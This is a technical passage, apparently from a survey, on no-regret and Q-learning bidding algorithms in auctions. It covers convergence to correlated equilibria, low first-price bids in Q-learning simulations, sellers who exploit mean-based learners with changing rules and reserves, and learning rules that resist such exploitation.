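If all bidders' swap regret vanishes, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, where the price in a first-price auction with fixed values is close to the second-highest value v_2. Ipsen and Skoulakis show how quickly this happens. Bids are multiples of 1/k between 0 and 1, and nobody bids above their value. If no bidder can gain more than ε per round by replacing bids, they prove that

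average revenue ≥ v_2 − 3/k − C ε k²,

where C is a constant. They obtain this from a linear program that minimises revenue over all approximate correlated equilibria. Earlier arguments extend to approximate equilibria too, but they replace k² with a factor that grows faster than any power of k.

For the last term to be at most order ε, swap regret per round must fall to order ε/k². The best general algorithms have total swap regret of order √(kT), or √(k/T) per round, so they need order k⁵/ε² rounds. With bids in whole cents and ε = 0.01, that is 10^14 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. At one auction per millisecond, this would take over 3,000 years. If all bidders use certain faster algorithms, the number of rounds falls to order nk²/ε. For two bidders, this is about two million rounds, or about half an hour at the same rate.

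These are upper bounds on the time needed, and Ipsen and Skoulakis report faster convergence in experiments with fixed and random values. They also show that some loss of order ε is unavoidable, but this result leaves open whether the factor k² is necessary.

Ipsen and Skoulakis's revenue bound is for fixed values, but Bürgermeister and colleagues note that the continuous first-price auction with symmetric independent private values has a unique correlated equilibrium, which is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. On a fine grid, bidders with small swap regret at every value should therefore end up close to that equilibrium.

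### Borrowing the bids for another value

Fujii goes further and asks whether a bidder could gain by using the bids its program chose for a different value. Suppose the highest rival bid alternates between 0.05 and 0.45, and the bidder can bid only in multiples of 0.1. At value 0.9, its program bids 0.1 when the highest rival bid is 0.05 and 0.5 when it is 0.45. At value 1, the program always bids 0.5 and earns 0.5 per round. Always bidding 0.1 would average only 0.45, so the bidder has no swap regret at value 1. But it would average 0.7 at value 1 if it used the bids chosen for value 0.9.

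Fujii's untruthful swap regret includes this missed gain. For each value, the comparison may borrow the bids for any other value and then replace each borrowed bid with another. With |V_i| values and K bids, his algorithm keeps this regret to order

√( T · max( ln |V_i|, K ln K ) ),

and he proves that no algorithm can achieve a better order. For ten values and eleven bids, K ln K is about 26, so the bound is about 0.005 per round after a million rounds, apart from a constant factor. The number of values would start to matter only above 11^11, or about 3 × 10^11. The algorithm is more complicated than a separate copy for each value, since it combines 1,110 small learners in this example.

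If all bidders keep untruthful swap regret small, their play approaches the set of communication equilibria, in which nobody gains by lying to the mediator about their value or by ignoring its recommendation. The limit of play is also a distribution over strategies, so it is a BCCE. A mediator could therefore implement the outcome of learning, which addresses Fujii's objection that bidders in a BCCE may have to follow bad recommendations. This result also relies on exact expected payoffs, and Fujii's guarantees cover welfare, not revenue.

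### Q-learning and low bids

Simulations with Q-learning gave much lower first-price revenue than these theorems predict. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two bidders with value 1 who could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. Bidders learned to bid 0.95, the one-shot Nash equilibrium, in second-price auctions, but their long-run average bid in first-price auctions was 0.24.

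A Q-learning bidder keeps an estimate of each bid's value, including its effect on future payoffs. It usually plays the bid with the highest estimate and sometimes experiments. After each auction, it updates only the estimate for the bid it used, with more weight on recent results.

Suppose both bidders bid 0.3 until one discovers that 0.4 wins every time. The other notices that 0.3 no longer wins and, after experimenting, also bids 0.4. Each now wins half the time at a higher price. Their estimates for 0.3 still reflect the time when both bid 0.3, so they soon try it again. This return to low bids is less likely in second-price auctions, where a winner has no reason to lower its bid, than in first-price auctions, where the winner learns to win by as little as possible.

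These bidders did not satisfy the no-regret condition. If both always bid 0.25, each would earn 0.375 on average, while one who switched to 0.30 would earn 0.70. Actual bids varied more, but comparing the bidders' payoffs with fixed bids of 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.6 still shows that every CCE on this grid has revenue of at least 0.30. Revenue was 0.24, so the two bidders' regret must have averaged at least 0.03 per round.

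The low bids disappeared when Banchio and Skrzypacz told bidders the lowest bid that would have won, and the bidders used that information to update their estimates for all bids. After both bidders move to 0.4, their estimates for 0.3 fall quickly because a bid of 0.3 would now lose. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format. Adding a third bidder also raised revenue but did not eliminate the low bids.

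Feng and colleagues got a different result with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each bid. Two bidders with uniform private values and a grid of 100 steps learned to bid close to half their values. Q-learning therefore does not always lead to low bids, although the two studies used different algorithms and bidder values.

| Experiment | Learning rule | No-regret guarantee | First-price outcome |
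|---|---|---|---|
| Kolumbus and Nisan, values 1 and 0.5 | Multiplicative weights | Yes | Price near 0.5 |
| Deng and colleagues, two values of 4 | Multiplicative weights | Yes | Both bid 3 |
| Deng and colleagues, two values of 4 | ε-greedy | No | Both bid 2 in 87% of runs, 3 in the rest |
| Feng and colleagues, private values | ε-greedy | No | Bids near half the value |
| Feng and colleagues, private values | Deep Q-learning | No | Bids near half the value |
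| Banchio and Skrzypacz, two values of 1 | Q-learning, own result only | No | Average bid 0.24 |
| Banchio and Skrzypacz, two values of 1 | Q-learning, all bids updated | No | Bids near the competitive level |

Later work also attributes the low bids to particular algorithms. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) traces them to specific implementations of Q-learning in which both bidders use the same algorithm. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) notes that the comparison between first-price and second-price auctions came entirely from Q-learning experiments, and tests two other learning algorithms in the same design. It adds that the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms instead solve the problem of spreading a limited budget over many auctions. Neither the Q-learning experiments nor the theorems on mean-based and gradient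 learners include a budget.

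## Sellers and bidders who exploit the learners

The convergence theorem assumes that the auction's rules never change and that every bidder learns. A seller who knows how bidders learn can earn more by changing the rules over time. Bidders can also exploit learners, by giving false instructions to their own software or by planning against a rival's software.

### Free items first, high prices later

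In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a seller facing a single bidder who draws a new value in every round. The bidder runs a separate mean-based algorithm for each value, so at each value it nearly always plays the bid with the highest average past payoff.

In their example, the bidder's value is 0.25 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. A seller who posts any of these values as a fixed price earns an average of 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Myerson proved in 1981 that no other one-shot selling method earns more from a bidder who responds optimally, so economists call this amount the Myerson revenue.

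Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 never wins, and a bid of 1 always wins, at a price of 0 in the first 600 rounds and 1 in the last 600. At value 0.5, bidding 1 gains 0.5 per free round and then loses 0.5 per paid round, so its average payoff stays above zero until the last round and the bidder keeps buying. At value 0.25, bidding 1 gains 0.25 per free round and then loses 0.75 per paid round, so the bidder stops buying after 200 paid rounds.

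| Value | Rounds with this value | Free items | Items bought at 1 | Bidder's payoff | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The seller earns 400, a third more than the best fixed price would earn. Yet the bidder has no regret at any value. Always bidding 0 would have earned nothing, and always bidding 1 would have earned 150, 0 and −150 at the three values. The bidder could have doubled its total payoff to 300 by taking the free items and then stopping, but no fixed bid achieves this.

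With more options, the seller can take almost everything. In Braverman and colleagues' general scheme, each option is unavailable at first, then free for a while, and then costs 1 until the end. One version has 59 options over 10,000 rounds. The first is free for 500 rounds, the second for the next 475, and each later free period is 5% shorter than the one before.

If a bidder's value is always 0.4, the first option has earned it 200 by round 500. That option then loses 0.6 per round while the second gains 0.4, so the second needs 200 rounds to catch up, and the bidder pays 1 in each of them. The bidder then uses the second option for free for 275 rounds, until that option also starts to cost 1. It therefore pays 1 in about 40% of rounds, an average of about 0.4 per round, which is its entire value. In total it pays about 3,800, while winning every round would be worth 4,000. At almost every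 other value, the share of paid rounds also matches the value, so the seller doesn't need to know how values are distributed.

In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extended this result to several mean-based bidders with the same value distribution. That case is harder because the seller can collect the full surplus only if the item goes to the bidder who values it most. As Braverman and colleagues point out, the seller then can't simply give the item away for a long period.

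### Why the fixed-auction bounds fail

The convergence proof assumes the same payoff function in every round. If the rules stayed fixed, a lone bidder would face the same choice each time. Under the BCCE inequalities, it would have to bid optimally at every value, so revenue could not exceed 0.25 per round.

Averaging the rules over time does not restore this bound. In the 1,200-round example, a bid of 1 costs 0.5 on average. A bidder with value 0.25 who paid that price in two thirds of its rounds would lose an average of 0.167 per round, which no BCCE allows. The actual bidder broke even because three quarters of its purchases were free. The record of strategies does not include this link between bids and prices.

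One could instead treat the seller as another player whose action is to choose the rules. The bidder's inequalities would then hold in this larger game, but they would be too weak to protect the bidder, since they allow the seller to take nearly all the surplus.

### Falling reserve prices

Both schemes work only if bidders bid far above their values, which a sensible bidder would not do in an ordinary first-price auction. But a seller can also lower the reserve price, the lowest bid it accepts, to exploit bidders who never overbid.

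With the same three values, suppose the seller runs a first-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 for 400 rounds and 0.25 for the remaining 800. At value 0.25, the bidder buys at 0.25 after the reserve falls and pays 100 in total. At value 0.5, it pays 0.5 until the reserve falls and 0.25 afterward, also paying 100 in total. (A tiny discount makes it willing to buy at 0.5.) At value 1, it pays 0.5 in all 300 rounds with that value, for a total of 150. It never switches to 0.25 because that bid would have earned nothing in the first 400 rounds, and the average payoff from bidding 0.25 doesn't match the average from bidding 0.5 until the last round.

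Revenue is 350. Solving Braverman and colleagues' linear program for these values confirms that no seller can collect more from a no-regret bidder who never overbids, as long as higher bids never lower the chance of winning or the payment. The advantage of falling reserves over a fixed price can be much larger. For some distributions with values between 1 and H, a fixed price earns 1, falling reserves earn on the order of ln ln H, and the expected value is about ln H.

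This scheme is much closer to real auctions than the menu of 59 options. Search engines rarely publish how they set reserves, and Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that reserves change over time even for keywords with a single bidder.

### Learning rules that cap the seller's revenue

The simplest defence uses the bids chosen for other values. In the first example, a bidder with value 0.5 would have earned 50 instead of 0 by using its own bids for value 0.25, which stopped winning after round 800. Braverman and colleagues therefore let the separate copy for each value either choose a bid directly or follow the copy for a lower value, and a no-regret rule learns which works best. Fujii's untruthful swap regret includes the same comparison.

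This limits revenue because the average chance of winning and the average payment at each value form a price list, and the bidder approximately prefers the entry for its own value. A seller could post the same list in a one-shot sale, so its revenue can exceed the Myerson revenue only by an amount that depends on the bidder's regret. If several bidders all use a version that can also follow the copies for higher values, the seller can do essentially no better than running Myerson's optimal auction in every round.

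Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, get a similar cap from online gradient ascent. Like Zhao's learner, theirs adjusts the share of values assigned to each bid, and they prove that the bidder's expected payoff is concave in these shares. The bidder's protection depends on what the algorithm does when a step takes it outside the valid range. An "agile" algorithm moves back to the nearest valid point and continues from there, while a "lazy" one keeps its position outside the range and uses the nearest valid point only to choose its bid.

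In a simplified case with one value, suppose a bidder with value 0.5 faces the seller who gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1. After each round, the bidder changes its probability of buying by 0.02 times the payoff from buying, so each free round adds 0.01 and each paid round subtracts 0.01. The agile algorithm caps the probability at 1, so it stops buying within 100 rounds after the price rises. The lazy algorithm applies the same changes to an uncapped score, and buys with probability 1 whenever the score is above 1. The score climbs to 6 and takes 500 paid rounds to fall back to 1, a delay that makes the lazy algorithm behave like a mean-based one.

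Zhao shows that agile projection can be replaced by any no-regret rule, including multiplicative weights, if the rule's feedback is the gradient of the payoff with respect to the shares. Suppose a bidder buys whenever its value is at least 0.5, which happens half the time, and the seller charges 1. Revenue is 0.5 per round. An honest seller would have to post a price of 0.5 to sell to exactly the same values, and would earn 0.25. The gradient is computed as if the bidder's value were the cutoff, 0.5, at every purchase, so it shows a gain of (1 − 0.5) · 0.5 = 0.25 from bidding 0 instead.

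That gain is exactly the seller's excess revenue over the honest price, and Zhao proves a similar identity for several bidders. In a free round, the excess is −0.25. Added up over all rounds, the excess is at most the rule's regret against always bidding 0. The honest auctions never earn more than the Myerson revenue, so

total revenue ≤ T · (Myerson revenue) + the sum of the bidders' regrets.

The table compares the three guarantees when every bidder uses the rule. K is the number of bids and n the number of bidders.

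| Learning rule | Auctions the seller may use | Order of the possible excess over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | Any that let bidders stay out | T^(3/4) |
| Kumar and colleagues | First-price with changing reserves | √T |
| Zhao, with multiplicative weights | Any where higher bids never lower the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing | n√(T log K) |

Unlike Zhao's rule, one of Kumar and colleagues' two algorithms does not need the bidder's value distribution, because it treats values as if they were uniform.

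### Misreporting to one's own software

Advertisers usually tell a bidding program what a click is worth and let it learn how to bid. With a mean-based program, reporting the true value may not be the best choice. Under the falling reserve, a bidder with value 1 pays 0.5 every round. If it told its program that the value was 0.5, it would still win every round but pay 1/3 on average, and its payoff over 300 rounds would rise from 150 to 200.

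A user can profit by misreporting their value to their own bidding program, even if the seller never changes the rules. Kolumbus and Nisan study pairs of multiplicative-weights programs that bid for users, each of whom reports a fixed value. In a second-price auction, a user with value 0.4 who reports truthfully loses to a rival with value 0.5. If the user reports 1 instead, the programs bid as in the earlier simulation with values 1 and 0.5, so the user almost always wins, at an average price of about 0.27, and makes a profit of about 0.13.

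Exaggerating even more lowers the price further, because the winning program bids below 0.5 less often in the early rounds. The losing program then has less incentive to raise its bids, which stay nearly uniform between 0 and 0.5. In the resulting game between users, the winner reports as high a value as it can, as long as the loser's report is somewhat less than twice the winner's true value.

First-price auctions give the opposite result. If the play of two mean-based programs converges, the price is close to the lower reported value, so the users effectively face a second-price auction with truthful bids. The user with value 0.4 would have to pay about 0.5 to win and so gains nothing by exaggerating. When people bid for themselves, the second-price auction is the one that rewards truthfulness.

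This result depends on selling one item. When two advertising slots are for sale and each bidder pays its own bid per click, Kolumbus and Nisan find an equilibrium between users in which one exaggerates as much as possible and the other underreports somewhat. The seller's share of welfare falls from 31% with truthful reports to 11%. Users also gain from misreporting in generalised second-price auctions for several slots, much as they do in the single-item version. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) extends the analysis beyond auctions and finds that users generally have an incentive to misreport.

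A better learning rule can remove most of this incentive. Under Kumar and colleagues' algorithm that assumes uniform values, misreporting gains at most order √T over T first-price auctions, even if rivals adapt to past bids, so the average gain per round goes to zero as T grows.

### A rival who plans ahead

A rival bidder can also exploit a learner without changing the auction's rules. Suppose a planner and a learner, each with value 1, compete in a first-price auction where ties go to the learner. The planner commits to the random bids from the low-revenue CCE of Feldman and colleagues, so every bid in the planner's range earns the learner 1/e on average. Bidding 0 slightly more often then makes 0 the learner's best reply. Once the learner bids 0, both bidders earn about 0.37 per round. If both used multiplicative weights, their bids would slowly rise to about 1 and they would earn almost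 nothing.

A planner's Stackelberg payoff is the most it can earn by committing to one randomized strategy when the other side plays its best reply. By playing that strategy in every round, the planner can get at least about this much on average against any no-regret learner. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, prove that varying the strategy over time can't earn more if the learner is mean-based and has a fixed, known value. To win cheaply, the planner needs the learner to bid low, and a mean-based learner bids low only while low bids would have done best on average against the planner's past bids.

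Private values give the planner more room. Suppose the planner has value 1 and the learner has value 2 or 4 with equal probability. A learner with value 4 cares more about winning, so the planner must bid 0 more often to keep it from raising its bid. One fixed strategy has to compromise between the two values and earns at most about 0.115 per round. The planner can instead deal with them in turn:

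1. It bids 0 in the first 60% of rounds.
2. It raises its bid gradually from 0 to 0.8 over the next 15%. At the end of this stage, a learner with value 4 would have earned the same on average from always bidding 0 (4 · 60/75 = 3.2) as from always bidding 0.8 (4 − 0.8 = 3.2). With suitably spaced bids, 0 stays the best reply at both values until then.
3. It raises its bid from 0 to 0.8 again over the last 25%. The learner now bids higher at value 4 but still bids 0 at value 2, where 0 earns 2 · 0.6 = 1.2 on average over all rounds, the same as 0.8.

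This plan earns about 0.149 per round, 30% more than the best fixed strategy. Rubinstein and Zhao use the same idea with values 2, 4, 8, ..., 2^m, and prove that the planner's advantage can grow in proportion to m.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that planners can beat the Stackelberg payoff against mean-based learners in some games with fixed payoffs, but not against learners with small swap regret. Mansour and co-authors (2022) proved that small swap regret is also necessary for this protection. For Bayesian games, they introduced polytope swap regret, which compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each whole strategy with another. Different mixtures of strategies can produce the same bidding probabilities, and the measure uses the mixtures that give the smallest regret.

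Mansour and co-authors proved that a planner can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff if the learner keeps this regret small. Rubinstein and Zhao proved the converse for games in which every type has a non-negligible probability. If a learning rule fails to keep this regret small in one such game, a planner can exploit the rule in some other game. The rules of Kumar and colleagues and of Zhao don't have to meet this requirement because they protect bidders only against sellers in single-item auctions, not against every opponent in every game.

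The planner with value 1 also shows that a learning rule with low regret need not be a best reply to other learning rules. While the learner bids 0, a fixed bid of 0.01 would win every round and earn 0.99. The planner earns 0.37 per round against this multiplicative-weights learner, so its regret is about 0.62 per round. But if the planner bid 0.01 every time, the learner would soon match that bid and win the ties. Regret leaves out this response because it is calculated with the learner's bids held fixed. A second multiplicative-weights bidder in the planner's place has almost no regret but ends up earning almost nothing.
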